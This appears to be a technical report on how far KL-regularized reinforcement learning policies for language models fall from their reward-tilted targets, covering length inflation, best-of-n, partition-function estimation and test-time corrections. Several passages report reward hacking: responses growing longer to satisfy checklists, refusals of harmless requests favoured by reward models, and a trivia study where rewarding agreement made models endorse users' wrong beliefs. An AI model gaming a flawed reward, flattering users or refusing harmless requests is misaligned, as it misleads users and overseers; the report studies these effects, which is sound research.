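Length is a harder case, because a correct reward can favor longer answers on some prompts. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues traced most excess length to reward models. Across three settings, much of the reward gained in training came from longer responses. A reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement over supervised models. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) also attributes excess length to reward models, which score longer answers higher regardless of quality.

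If reward models are the cause, changing the reward should shorten responses without any change to the network. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary GRPO increased Qwen3-8B's average response length on a chat benchmark from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. With a reward rescaled to discourage needless length, the average was 1,178 tokens, and the benchmark score rose from 77.2 to 92.8. The same network could therefore give better answers at almost the original length, so sharing one network across prompts had not forced the longer responses.

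Other studies are consistent with this explanation but less decisive. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), average length rose from 2,086 to 5,778 characters as responses satisfied more items on a checklist. Length was correlated with the items that required something to be present but almost unrelated to those that required something to be absent. The study does not establish causation. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), PPO's responses approached the maximum length, and a KL penalty shortened them. Either a flawed reward or a trait that had spread too far would produce this result.

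The best evidence on whether training effects spread between prompts comes from *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), which trained models on different mixes of math and open-ended prompts. Training lengthened responses only on open-ended prompts. On a math benchmark, every trained model averaged between 433 and 557 tokens, close to the original model's 466. This tendency to write more did not spread to math, which counts against the third prediction.

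The same experiments showed some spread in the other direction. On a chat benchmark, the original model averaged 668 tokens. Models trained with an answer checker averaged 434 to 440, and one trained on math prompts with a reward model averaged 400. Training on chat prompts with the reward model gave 729 tokens, and training on a mixture of math and chat gave 665. The mixture produced shorter chat answers than chat training alone, as a frequency-weighted average would predict, but fewer updates on chat prompts could have had the same effect.

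The training algorithm can also affect length. *R²PO* (2026) attributes some verbosity to GRPO, under which a longer wrong answer can receive a smaller penalty on each token. After 100 steps of GRPO, wrong answers on a set of math problems grew from 281 to 295 tokens, while correct ones stayed at about 212. This increase is much smaller than the doubling seen on chat prompts, and it would be an optimization gap.

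The evidence favors reward error as the main cause of systematic errors in length. It does not rule out a smaller contribution from sharing one policy across prompts, because none of these studies estimated the best length for each prompt separately under the training reward.

### A test that separates reward errors from sharing

Best-of-n sampling can test the reward on each prompt separately. It draws n responses from the reference model and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. No weights change, so common prompts can't influence rare ones. If the selected responses show the same error as the trained policy, such as excessive length or refusal of harmless requests, the reward favors that error. If only the trained policy makes the error, the cause is the training, the network or the sharing of one policy across prompts. The comparison is fair only if both methods move about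 equally far from the reference model, since a small n applies a weaker tilt.

A second comparison helps separate the remaining causes. One can train a separate copy of the model on each prompt in a sample, with the same reward and algorithm, as Li and colleagues did.

| Best-of-n | Separate copy for each prompt | Shared policy | Most likely source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Error | Error | Reward |
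| No error | Error | Error | Algorithm or network |
| No error | No error | Error | Sharing |

Even the last result would not show whether the best shared policy makes the error or training failed to find that policy. The test prompts should also come from the training set, because otherwise poor generalization could be mistaken for an effect of sharing.

Best-of-64 sampling can hide a reward model's preference for refusals. If each sample from the reference model refuses a harmless prompt with probability 0.4%, a set of 64 samples has only a 23% chance of containing a refusal. Best-of-64 would then answer most harmless prompts even if the reward model strongly preferred refusals. Adding a standard refusal to the candidates and comparing its score with theirs avoids this problem.

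In a brief search, we found no published study that runs this test for refusal or length, so we don't know how much of the error in those behaviors under learned reward models comes from sharing one policy across prompts. In Bottman and Oblomkov's program-judging task, the reward rule implies that best-of-n would choose the verdict "correct" for a correct program whenever that verdict appeared among the samples. The trained models gave it only about half the time at the highest reward setting. Reward error can't explain that difference, though the comparison covers only one deliberately simple reward.

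## Measured distances between trained policies and their targets

Comparing best-of-n, separate copies and a shared policy can show where an error comes from but doesn't measure the gap. The gap is defined by a KL divergence from the tilted target, and measuring that divergence requires the partition function Z(x).

### The unknown constant

Rearranging the identity for one prompt's objective gives

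KL(π‖π*) = E_π[ log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) − r(x,y)/β ] + log Z(x).

The average is easy to estimate from the policy's own responses, their rewards and two log-probabilities. Estimating log Z(x) is harder. *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026) describes it as the theoretical ceiling on performance under the KL constraint, so without it we can't tell how far a policy is below that ceiling. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) instead estimates log Z(x) minus the divergence, which is enough to rank methods on the same prompt but not to measure any method's distance from the target.

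The obvious way to estimate Z(x) is to average exp(r/β) over samples from the reference model. Suppose one response in a million is correct and earns a reward of 1, all others earn 0, and β is 0.05. Then Z(x) is about 486 and its logarithm is 6.2. But 1,000 samples have a 99.9% chance of including no correct response, which would make the estimate of log Z(x) zero. The untrained reference model would then appear to match the target exactly, although it is 6.2 nats away.

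### Bounds from both sides

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, bound log Z(x) from below and above. Both bounds start from importance sampling, which draws K responses from any convenient distribution q and gives each one the weight

w(y) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / q(y).

The average weight equals Z(x) in expectation. Its logarithm is on average a lower bound on log Z(x), because an underestimate lowers the logarithm more than an equal overestimate raises it.

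The upper bound requires one of the K responses to be an exact sample from the target. Such samples tend to have large weights, so the logarithm of the average weight is too high in expectation. In the one-in-a-million example, with q equal to the reference model and K = 1,000, the bounds are about 0.01 and 13.1, too far apart for the estimate to be useful. With ten million samples, they are 6.13 and 6.24.

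If the tilt multiplies each reference probability by a factor between 0 and 1, one can get exact target samples by drawing responses from the reference model and keeping each with a probability equal to its factor. A more selective target requires more draws, and one of Zhao and colleagues' tasks could require hundreds of thousands. For some sharper targets, they had no exact samples and therefore no upper bound.

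### Scoring unfinished responses

Importance sampling wastes computation because it weights a response only once it is complete. Sequential Monte Carlo builds K responses in parallel. After each token, it weights the unfinished responses, copies promising ones and drops others.

This requires estimating how promising an unfinished response is. The ideal estimate is V, the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's completions of that response. Zhao and colleagues train a network to approximate V and call its output a twist function. Training raises the twist on openings of responses sampled exactly or approximately from the target, and lowers it on openings that the current twists weight too heavily. Errors in the twists loosen the bounds but don't bias the estimate of Z(x), because the final weights use the true reward.

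The twists can also guide generation directly, by multiplying the reference model's probability for each next token. One test targeted ten-token story openings that a classifier scored as more than 99% likely to be toxic. Plain sampling from the reference model generally found none. Sequential Monte Carlo with learned twists eventually produced tight bounds, and using the twists to choose tokens produced them with orders of magnitude fewer samples.

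### Distances on two small models

Zhao and colleagues used estimates of log Z(x) to measure how far several trained policies were from their targets. They used two models that are tiny by current standards: TinyStories-33M, which has 33 million parameters and writes simple children's stories, and GPT-2 Medium, which has about 350 million parameters.

Two tasks each had a single fixed prompt. In the first, TinyStories continued "Once upon a time, there was a", and the target multiplied each continuation's probability by a classifier's probability that it was toxic. In the second, GPT-2 continued "I bought this", and the target multiplied each continuation's probability by a classifier's probability that the text was a one-star review. In this report's notation, the reward is the logarithm of the classifier's probability and β is 1.

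In the third task, infilling, the TinyStories model wrote 15 tokens between the same story opening and a given ten-token ending, such as "others and make them feel safe. Mia liked to". Each ending had its own target, which was the model's distribution over the missing text given that ending. One network handled all endings, and the reported distances are averages over 2,000 of them. A shorter version had two missing tokens and a one-token ending.

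The table compares PPO, which minimizes the reverse KL, with distributional policy gradient (DPG), which minimizes the forward KL using exact or approximate target samples. Distances are in nats.

| Task | Tokens written | PPO, reverse KL | PPO, forward KL | DPG, reverse KL | DPG, forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic stories | 20 | 0.98 | 1.32 | 1.09 | 1.12 |
| One-star reviews | 10 | 1.04 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
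| Infilling | 15 | 19.4 | 14.1 | 13.3 | 4.9 |
| Short infilling | 2 | 0.52 | 1.09 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

On the single-prompt tasks, which have no amortization gap, PPO ended about 1 nat from its target. PPO minimizes reverse KL, but on one-star reviews a policy guided by learned twists had a reverse KL of 0.55, about half of PPO's. PPO's result there varied considerably between runs.

On infilling, PPO's reverse KL was nearly 20 times as large. Its forward KL was almost three times DPG's, which suggests that the PPO policy had dropped many good ways of filling the gap. The differences between methods are more reliable than the absolute distances, because an error in the estimate of log Z(x) shifts every method's reverse KL by the same amount.

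### Why infilling was harder

The tasks differed in more than whether one network was shared across many endings, so sharing may not explain the whole jump from 1 to 19 nats.

Infilling has a much sharper target than toxicity. A toxicity classifier gives a whole text one score, whereas an infilling ending contains ten tokens that all have to fit. If a poor response makes each token ten times less likely, the response's log-weight falls by 23 nats. The toxicity policy was trained on about 205,000 responses for a single target. The infilling policies were trained on about 550,000, but each update drew 100 new endings, so the same long ending would rarely have appeared twice.

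The model's body processed the ending and the generated text separately. Only a small network on top combined them, and it used a single vector for the whole ending, so any detail missing from that vector could not influence the response. An ordinary language model doesn't have this restriction because it attends to the whole prompt.

Sharing one network doesn't necessarily produce large distances. In the short infilling task, one network again handled many endings, but the reverse KL was only 0.52 nats for PPO and 0.16 nats for DPG. This task was easier in other ways, since it required only two tokens and the same one-token endings would have recurred often during training.

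Part of PPO's distance on the long task is an optimization gap. DPG reached an average reverse KL of 13.3 nats with the same architecture, so at least 6 of PPO's 19.4 nats come from failing to find better shared weights. DPG's advantage probably comes partly from using exact target samples. In a separate toxicity experiment with a single target, replacing approximate target samples with the same number of exact ones reduced DPG's reverse KL from 2.35 to 1.51 nats.

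The other 13.3 nats could come from any of the three gaps. Zhao and colleagues found that a separately trained transformer with a larger output network did substantially better on infilling than smaller trainable parts, so capacity mattered. They didn't train a separate copy for each ending, a test that would have shown whether sharing made the larger network necessary.

### Evidence from newer work

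No published study seems to have repeated these measurements on a larger policy trained by reinforcement learning. Kruszewski and colleagues judged their theorem-proving policies mainly by how many problems the policies solved and how often.

Newer work with sequential Monte Carlo mostly evaluates methods that sample from a target while generating text, without training a policy. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (2026) reports that even in a relatively simple setting, a practical number of parallel samples was too small to bring the output distribution close to the target, so it used a weaker measure of closeness based on log-probabilities.

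### Best-of-n compared at equal KL

Best-of-n provides an indirect measurement on larger models. Its divergence from the reference model is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or 3.2 nats for n = 64. If rewards have no ties, its response has a higher reward than a fresh sample from the reference model n/(n + 1) of the time. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) finds that, in its examples, this win rate is close to the best any policy could achieve at the same divergence.

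Trained policies have often done worse than best-of-n. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) likewise describes best-of-n as often achieving a higher win rate than KL-regularized reinforcement learning at the same KL.

If a policy earns less reward than best-of-n at the same KL from the reference model, its objective is lower by the same amount. The tilted target's objective is at least as high as that of best-of-n, so the policy falls short of the target by at least that amount. For example, if the policy earns 0.05 less reward and β is 0.1, its average reverse KL from the target is at least 0.5 nats. This bound applies to the approximation, amortization and optimization gaps combined.

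In *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024) compared best-of-n with trained policies, using a GPT-2 model that wrote movie reviews. The same sentiment classifier supplied the reward for training and evaluation, so errors in the reward could not explain the difference. Best-of-n gave the best trade-off between reward and KL, ahead of PPO, DPO and two methods that train a policy to imitate best-of-n. Their own imitation method, which minimizes the reverse KL to the best-of-n distribution, came closest. Among the trained policies, it accounted for half of the points on the frontier of reward against KL, compared with 33% for PPO and 10% for DPO. Fine-tuning on the responses that best-of-n selected gave a poor trade-off.

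They repeated the comparison with a 2.8-billion-parameter model that summarized Reddit posts, using n = 100. Best-of-n again had the highest win rate and reward, and their imitation method came closest to it overall among the trained policies. A larger reward model than the one used in training gave the scores, so these results also reflect how well the training reward transferred. The trained policies performed about as well on unfamiliar topics as on topics from training, so the change of topic explains little of their shortfall from best-of-n.

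### A target with a known partition function

Part of PPO's disadvantage comes from its objective. Best-of-n uses only the ranking of responses within each prompt, while PPO uses the raw scores. A single β therefore produces a stronger tilt on prompts where the reward model's scores are widely spread than on prompts where they are close together.

In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024) compared the score a helpful-dialogue reward model gave each response with the response's rank among the reference model's responses to the same prompt, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average difference was 0.22, and a correction based on each prompt's quantiles reduced it to 0.02. They then trained a version of PaLM 2 by reinforcement learning on rewards rescaled using each prompt's median score. This gave a better trade-off between win rate and KL than two other training methods, including one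 that imitates best-of-n. Changing the reward may therefore remove some of a trained policy's deficit, even though one network still serves every prompt.

Their analysis also shows that best-of-n can itself be a tilted target. Let F(x,y) be the share of the reference model's responses to x that score below y. If ties are rare and each individual response is improbable, best-of-n produces y with probability proportional to

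π_ref(y|x) F(x,y)^(n−1).

This is the tilted target for the reward log F with β = 1/(n − 1). Samples from the reference model have values of F spread evenly between 0 and 1, so Z(x) is the average of F^(n−1), which is 1/n on every prompt. The distance of any policy from this target is then

KL(π‖π_ref) − (n − 1) E_π log F − log n.

For the reference model and n = 4, the distance is 3 − log 4, or 1.6 nats. The formula needs no bounds on Z(x), so it could turn existing comparisons with best-of-n into measured distances, but it does require estimates of F. Amini and colleagues found that 250 reference samples per prompt gave nearly the same estimates as 600. But a response that scores below all 250 has an estimated F of zero and an infinite penalty, so estimating F for rare bad responses takes many more samples.

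### Training with very few parameters

Experiments with small adapters appear to show that sharing one policy across prompts does little harm. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a model's weight matrices and adds to each one a trainable product of two thin matrices. At rank 1, the two thin matrices are a single column and a single row.

In 2025, Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reported that rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning when training the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on mathematics with reinforcement learning. This is because a reward conveys roughly one bit per response, so training on 10,000 problems with 32 responses each supplies at most about 320,000 bits, while the adapter has 3 million parameters.

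*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) presents TinyLoRA, a method that trains a short list of numbers and uses fixed random matrices to turn them into changes throughout the network. With 13 trained numbers, reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, from 76% to 91%. With 120 numbers, it reached 95%. Supervised fine-tuning reached only 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120.

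Thirteen 16-bit numbers hold 208 bits, less than 0.03 bits for each of the 7,500 training problems. They can't store a separate correction for each problem, so most of the gain must come from a change that helps on many problems. This is evidence that sharing one policy across problems does not lose much reward on this kind of task.

Training only 196 parameters can achieve most of the gain from full fine-tuning, but this depends on the starting model. On six math benchmarks, full fine-tuning raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 40.3% to 55.2%, and training 196 parameters achieved 87% of that gain. For Qwen2.5-7B-Math, full fine-tuning raised the average from 37.2% to 59.5%, but training 196 parameters achieved only 29% of the gain.

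Neither result shows that a policy matches its tilted targets. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) points out that distance to the target corresponds to a shortfall in the regularized objective, not in expected reward alone. The GSM8K runs had no KL penalty, so they had no tilted target. The runs on harder problems used β = 0.001, so the target multiplies the reference model's odds of a correct answer by e^1000. Unless the reference model's chance of success is extremely small, the target is almost always correct, and each percentage point of the policy's failure rate adds about 10 nats to the reverse KL.

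On the MATH500 benchmark, the policy with a 196-parameter adapter scored 76.6%, close to the 78.2% from full fine-tuning. If these scores approximate the policies' success rates when sampling, their average distances from the targets are at least about 230 and 220 nats, respectively, so both policies are far from the optimum of the objective.

Similarly, the argument about bits shows only that the adapter has room for what the model learned from the rewards during training. A policy that matches every target might need information that those rewards did not provide.

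### A direct experiment

Researchers could measure the gap directly by training a separate copy of a model on each prompt and another copy on all the prompts together, then comparing the copies' KL to the same targets. No published study seems to have done this for a language model.

Binary rewards would make the experiment practical, because Z(x) then depends only on the reference model's success rate A:

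Z(x) = 1 − A + A e^(1/β).

For a prompt with a 10% success rate, 10,000 reference samples determine log Z(x) to within about 0.03 nats. Exact target samples are also easy to collect by keeping every correct response and keeping each wrong one with probability e^(−1/β). These samples can be used to measure the forward KL, which reveals solutions the policy has dropped. A moderate β, such as 0.2, would keep the distance from depending almost entirely on the error rate. At β = 0.2, the target for this prompt succeeds 94% of the time.

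All copies should start from the reference model, use the same algorithm, reward and set of trainable weights, and train until their objectives stop improving. The prompts should come from the training set. Small adapters would make the separate copies practical to store. At 16 bits per parameter, 200 rank-1 adapters for an 8-billion-parameter model take about 1.2 gigabytes, compared with 3.2 terabytes for 200 full copies. The measured gaps would then apply to adapters of that size.

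Suppose the separate copies end an average of 0.1 nats from their targets and the shared copy ends 0.6 nats away. The 0.5-nat difference could reflect amortization or the difficulty of training on many prompts. To distinguish them, one could train a new shared copy to imitate the separate ones, then continue reinforcement learning from there. If it ended 0.3 nats away, at least 0.3 of the original 0.6 would be an optimization gap, because the first shared copy would have missed better weights that were available to it. A gap that grew with the number of prompts per copy, shrank with larger adapters and barely changed with longer training would suggest amortization.

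Measuring small distances requires many samples. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) notes that the standard estimate can be negative, although the true divergence never is. If a policy is 0.02 nats from its target, the log-ratio of their probabilities typically has a standard deviation of about 0.2 across responses. With 100 responses, the standard error is about as large as the distance.

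In the closest existing experiment, Li and colleagues compared shared and separate transformers on multiplication problems, but they tracked wrong answers instead of the distance to a target. Repeating the experiment with a KL penalty in every run could give a first measurement of that distance without sampling error, because the model is small enough to calculate every answer's probability.

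## Extra computation on each prompt, and the case for leaving the gap open

A developer who finds an amortization gap can enlarge the shared network, change its mix of training prompts, or use extra computation on each prompt to correct the network's answer. Researchers in variational inference built such corrections for encoders, and most of these have counterparts for language models. The corrections are worth the extra computation only if the reward-tilted optimum is better than the shared policy, which depends on how accurate the reward is.

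### Refining an encoder's output

*Semi-Amortized Variational Autoencoders* (2018) uses the encoder's output as a first guess. For a data point x, the encoder proposes parameters λ₀, and K steps of gradient ascent on that point's ELBO improve them:

λ_(k+1) = λ_k + α ∇_λ L(x, λ_k),

where α is the step size. During training, the gradient passes back through all K steps to the encoder, which therefore learns to propose good starting points. The refined parameters don't have to come from a shared function, so with enough steps they can reach at least a local optimum for that data point. The approximation gap remains, because the family of distributions is the same.

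Each data point needs K gradient steps in training and at test time. Pollastro, Apicella and colleagues (2026) point out in *Instance-Adaptive Parametrization for Amortized Variational Inference* that training also has to keep track of the whole sequence of steps, so memory use grows with K.

Iterative amortization replaces the fixed gradient step with a learned one. Marino and colleagues trained the network in their robot controllers to revise its own output, and it was about ten times as efficient as a standard gradient optimizer or a standard sampling-based one. Computation grows linearly with the number of revisions, but the improvements shrink quickly, and even one revision worked well. The same network also worked without retraining when they switched the running robot to a new objective, which used value estimates from a learned model of its movements.

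Other methods avoid repeated steps. *Recursive Inference for Variational Autoencoders* (2020) uses an encoder that outputs a mixture of distributions in a single pass. It reports higher test likelihood than semi-amortized methods on several benchmarks, with much faster inference.

Pollastro and colleagues start from a trained encoder with weights φ and add a second network h, called a hypernetwork, that reads the data point and adjusts those weights:

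φ(x) = φ + h(x; ψ).

If h outputs zero, the encoder is the same as the original, so the best achievable ELBO can't be lower than before. Training may not reach that ELBO, because the guarantee covers only what the model can represent.

They tested the method on synthetic data with the decoder fixed to the true generating process, so that only inference could improve. The ELBO rose from −7.83 to −6.36 nats. But the adaptive encoder had 68 parameters in total, compared with 20 in the original. An ordinary encoder with 68 parameters reached −6.84, so extra size alone could provide about two-thirds of the gain. An ordinary encoder needed about 116 parameters to match the adaptive one. On MNIST test images, the ELBO rose from −79.42 to −78.68, but the decoder was also trained further, so better inference may not explain the whole gain.

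The hypernetwork uses the same weights ψ for every data point, so the adaptive encoder is a more efficient shared function with its own amortization gap. Gradient refinement instead fits each data point separately.

### Resampling the responses to one prompt

A language model's distribution over responses has no short list of parameters to refine, so the simplest correction works on samples. Draw K responses from the shared policy, give each one the weight

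w(y) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / π_θ(y|x),

and return one of them with probability proportional to its weight. The policy supplies the first guess, and the weights correct it for this prompt.

The returned response's distribution never has a larger reverse KL from the tilted target than the policy does, and under mild conditions this KL approaches zero as K grows. The same effect appears in VAEs, where *Amortized Inference Regularization* cites a proof that using k weighted samples is equivalent, on average, to using one sample from a more flexible encoder.

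In the earlier example with two equally common prompts and one shared logit, the best shared policy answers A 62.2% of the time on both prompts, and its average divergence from the targets is 0.246 nats. Without changing the weights, resampling from two draws reduces this to 0.071 nats, and resampling from eight reduces it to 0.003. On the second prompt, where the target probability of A is 26.9%, resampling from eight draws lowers the probability of A from 62.2% to 31.2%.

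Real responses can require many more draws, because the number needed grows roughly exponentially with the forward KL from the target to the policy. In the infilling experiments of Zhao and colleagues, that divergence was 4.9 nats for DPG and 14.1 for PPO, which suggests about 130 draws for DPG and more than a million for PPO. Resampling cannot recover responses that the policy never produces.

Rejection sampling from the reference model, described earlier, gives exact samples from the target. With a binary reward, the expected number of draws is

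1 / (A + (1 − A) e^(−1/β)),

where A is the reference model's success rate. This never exceeds 1/A or e^(1/β), so exact sampling is cheap when the prompt is easy or the tilt is weak. Dandapanthula and colleagues use rejection sampling for a related reweighted distribution and suggest fine-tuning a model to produce it when acceptance is too rare. Their alternative brings amortization back.

Corrected samples can also train the shared network. *Aligning Few-Step Generative Model via Amortizing Sample-Based Variational Inference* moves a set of samples towards a reward-tilted distribution, then trains a generator to reproduce the moved samples. The paper applies this method to image generation and robot control. The trained generator needs no correction at test time, but what one set of weights can represent still limits its outputs.

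### Decoding with a learned value function

Resampling can waste whole responses. A decoder could instead sample the target exactly if V, the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's completions, were known after every possible next token. It would draw each token with probability proportional to the token's reference probability times V. In *Q♯*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) train a separate network to estimate V and leave the reference model's weights unchanged.

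Their algorithm starts a response with the current guided decoder, switches to the reference model at a random point, and records the final reward. The value network learns to predict the distribution of that reward from the unfinished text. For a binary reward this is one number, the success probability p, and then

V = 1 − p + p e^(1/β).

The predicted distribution does not depend on β, so one value network can serve any strength of tilt. Using the guided decoder for the openings matters because the network has to be accurate on the texts that decoder produces.

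Earlier methods guided decoding by the expected reward instead. Zhou and colleagues show why this misses the tilted target. Suppose one opening always leads to a reward of 0.1, while 5% of completions from another earn 1 and the rest earn 0. If the reference model chooses each opening half the time and β is 0.1, guidance by expected reward chooses the first opening 62% of the time. The tilted target chooses the second 99.8% of the time, because later tokens can be chosen to reach a completion that earns 1.

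The method converges to the tilted target if the class of value networks contains the true reward distribution. The realizability condition therefore still applies, but to the value function instead of the policy. One value network serves every prompt, so it can have an amortization gap too. Computing V for the satisfiability prompts discussed earlier also remains intractable. The bound on the shortfall includes the number of possible tokens and a factor that can be as large as e^(1/β) for rewards between 0 and 1, or about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

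Small errors in p matter when the tilt is strong. At β = 0.1, an opening with a success probability of 0.1% has a V of about 23, and one with 0.2% has a V of about 45. A value network that can't distinguish them gets their relative odds wrong by a factor of two.

Zhou and colleagues used this β with a 1-billion-parameter value network. The network raised the accuracy of Llama 3 8B on grade-school math problems from 69.1% to 78.4%, at a KL of 2.65 from the reference model. Guidance by expected reward reached 77.8% at a KL of 6.39. On harder problems, a 1-billion-parameter network raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B from 60.6% to 63.1%, and a 3-billion-parameter network raised it to 64.1%.

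These decoders were still far from their targets. At β = 0.1, the target solves a problem about 96% of the time even if the reference model solves it only once in a thousand attempts. The guided 8B and 70B models improved on their reference models at a small KL, but they missed most of the possible gain.

Value guidance did much better than policy training on a path-finding task. The model receives a graph with several paths leading out from a center and must write the path to a given goal. Ordinary pretraining teaches it to pick a first step at random and follow that path to its end, a shortcut that succeeds 20% of the time when there are five paths. Two policy-training methods did no better than the shortcut, and DPO's accuracy fell to zero. Value guidance was almost always correct on new graphs, and guidance by expected reward also solved the task. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a transformer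 has difficulty unlearning the shortcut. If so, the failure is an optimization gap, and guidance can correct more than the amortization gap.

### Updating the weights for one problem

Training a copy of the model on a single prompt removes the amortization gap by definition. But the best-known systems that train at test time are designed to find one good answer, not to match a distribution.

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes proofs in Lean by combining a 3-billion-parameter network with a tree search over proof steps. When search alone does not solve a problem, AlphaProof generates many variants of it, such as simplifications and generalizations, and continues reinforcement learning on them, with Lean checking every proof. The network still shares its weights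 across prompts, but all of them are related to one target problem.

The gains were large on a set of past International Mathematical Olympiad problems that excluded geometry:

| Method | Computation per problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% |
| Search | 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% |
| Training on variants | 50 TPU-days | 53.9% |
| Training on variants | 500 TPU-days | 58.3% |

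A TPU is Google's processor for neural networks. The largest budget is 1,000 times the 12 hours of search, and 160 problems at that budget would use as much computation as AlphaProof's main reinforcement learning phase. The results don't isolate the benefit of separate weights, because search used much less computation and the extra training could also have closed an optimization gap.

AlphaProof's reward is −1 for each proof step, which favors short proofs. Its training has no tilted target in the sense used here, and one verified proof is enough to solve a problem.

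In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) say they want one great solution and don't care about average performance. Their method, TTT-Discover, trains a low-rank adapter on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b for a single scientific or engineering problem. A run has 50 steps with 512 attempts each and costs about $500. New attempts often start from earlier promising solutions. On one GPU programming task, the resulting code ran in 1,161 microseconds, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry.

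The training objective for a given starting point is log E_π exp(bR), where R is the reward and b sets how strongly the best attempts dominate. Without a penalty, the optimum is a policy that always produces the best solution. TTT-Discover adds a KL penalty towards the original model. If its weight is c and b is held fixed, setting the derivative to zero gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp( w(y)/c ), with w(y) = exp(bR(y)) / E_π exp(bR).

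The reward is now inside two exponentials, so this optimum favors the best solutions much more strongly than the tilted target for R does. The algorithm also adjusts b during training, so the target is not fixed.

Ordinary KL-regularized training on one prompt would aim at the tilted target, but it would need a separate run and a separate adapter for each prompt. The main options compare as follows:

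| Method | Extra work on each prompt | Aim | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling from the policy | K responses and their rewards | Tilted target | Approaches the target as K grows |
| Rejection sampling | Up to 1/A responses on average for binary rewards | Tilted target | Exact |
| Value-guided decoding | Value estimates at every token | Tilted target | Exact if V is exact |
| AlphaProof's test-time training | Up to 500 TPU-days | One proof | Lean verifies any proof found |
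| TTT-Discover | 25,600 attempts, about $500 | One best solution | None that it finds the best |

Best-of-n also returns one high-scoring answer, but its output distribution is itself a tilted target, with the tilt based on the response's rank rather than its raw reward. The comparison at equal KL used this fact.

### Restricting the encoder on purpose

All of these methods assume that a smaller gap is better. *Amortized Inference Regularization*, as mentioned earlier, instead restricts the encoder to improve generalization.

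One of its methods adds random noise to the encoder's input during training. With an unlimited encoder, the best output for a point x is a compromise between the posteriors of nearby training points. Closer points count more, and more noise spreads the weight over more points. If those posteriors belong to the encoder's family, the compromise is a weighted average of their natural parameters. For a distribution over two answers, the natural parameter is the logit, so this is the same averaging that created the gap in the two-prompt example.

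On MNIST test images, adding noise reduced the inference gap, which includes both the approximation and amortization gaps, from 8.54 to 6.34 nats and improved the log-likelihood by about 0.5 nats. A larger encoder increased the gap to 11.32 nats and lowered the log-likelihood by 0.5 nats. On OMNIGLOT, a set of handwritten characters, noise improved the log-likelihood by 1 nat but slightly increased the inference gap. Too much noise caused underfitting.

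Part of this benefit comes from the decoder, which overfits less when it trains with a smoother encoder. Reinforcement learning has no counterpart to this because the tilted target is fixed. The benefit could still carry over as better performance on unseen prompts, but these experiments on small image datasets provide only indirect evidence for that.

Even for VAEs, the argument does not rule out extra computation. Taking more weighted samples weakens the effect of the restriction, but models trained with 64 samples per image still benefited from it. On MNIST, noise reduced their inference gap from 4.41 to 3.01 nats. A developer could similarly restrict a shared policy to improve generalization and then correct its answers by resampling.

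### Better optimizers and wrong values

A second argument for leaving the gap open comes from Marino and colleagues. Their controllers choose actions using learned estimates of Q, which contain errors. An optimizer that searches more thoroughly is more likely to find actions whose values are overestimated. Those inflated values then become training targets for the Q networks, which can make the errors grow. Marino and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why more powerful policy optimizers are uncommon.

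The usual safeguard against overestimation trains two Q networks and uses the lower estimate, which equals the mean of the two minus one standard deviation. If the estimates are 10 and 6, it uses 6. With this safeguard, the controller that revised its output several times still overestimated values more than the ordinary policy did, and its policy changed faster. Marino and colleagues then subtracted 2.5 standard deviations instead, which gives 3 in this example. This reduced the overestimation and made training more stable.

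With the heavier penalty on uncertain values, the better optimizer still achieved the gains in reward described earlier. The experiment therefore supports correcting the estimates before optimizing harder, rather than keeping a weak optimizer.

### Matching a flawed reward

Reward models create a similar risk. Let h be the true reward and r the learned one. The tilted target for r maximizes the learned objective, but it can be worse than the reference model under h.

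Consider policies that have moved part of the way towards the target, π_t ∝ π_ref exp(t r/β), where t rises from 0 at the reference model to 1 at the target. Write J_h for the KL-regularized objective with h as the reward. Then

dJ_h/dt = (1/β) [ Cov(h, r) − t Var(r) ],

with both terms calculated under π_t. Moving closer to the target helps as long as the slope of a regression of h on r exceeds t. With a perfect reward, the slope is 1 and every step up to the target helps. If the slope is 0.5 throughout, the best policy is halfway there, and closing the remaining distance reduces true performance.

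Dandapanthula and colleagues measured how much harm a policy can do when it matches its target perfectly. A language model answered trivia questions after the user had stated a wrong belief, choosing only between the correct answer and the user's. A judge model rewarded agreement with the user. With two possible answers, the researchers could calculate the tilted target exactly, so the approximation, amortization and optimization gaps were all zero. At β = 0.25 in the notation used here, the share of wrong answers rose from 3.1% to 37.7%.

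If every question resembled the average one, this tilt would multiply the odds of a wrong answer by about 19. A policy that moved only halfway to the target, at t = 0.5, would be wrong about 12% of the time. Stopping there would avoid most of the added errors, although the reference model would still make fewer.

Extra computation on each prompt can have the same effect as closer training. Suppose 1% of a model's responses contain a fault that the reward model scores highly. Best-of-64 sampling then selects a faulty response 47% of the time.

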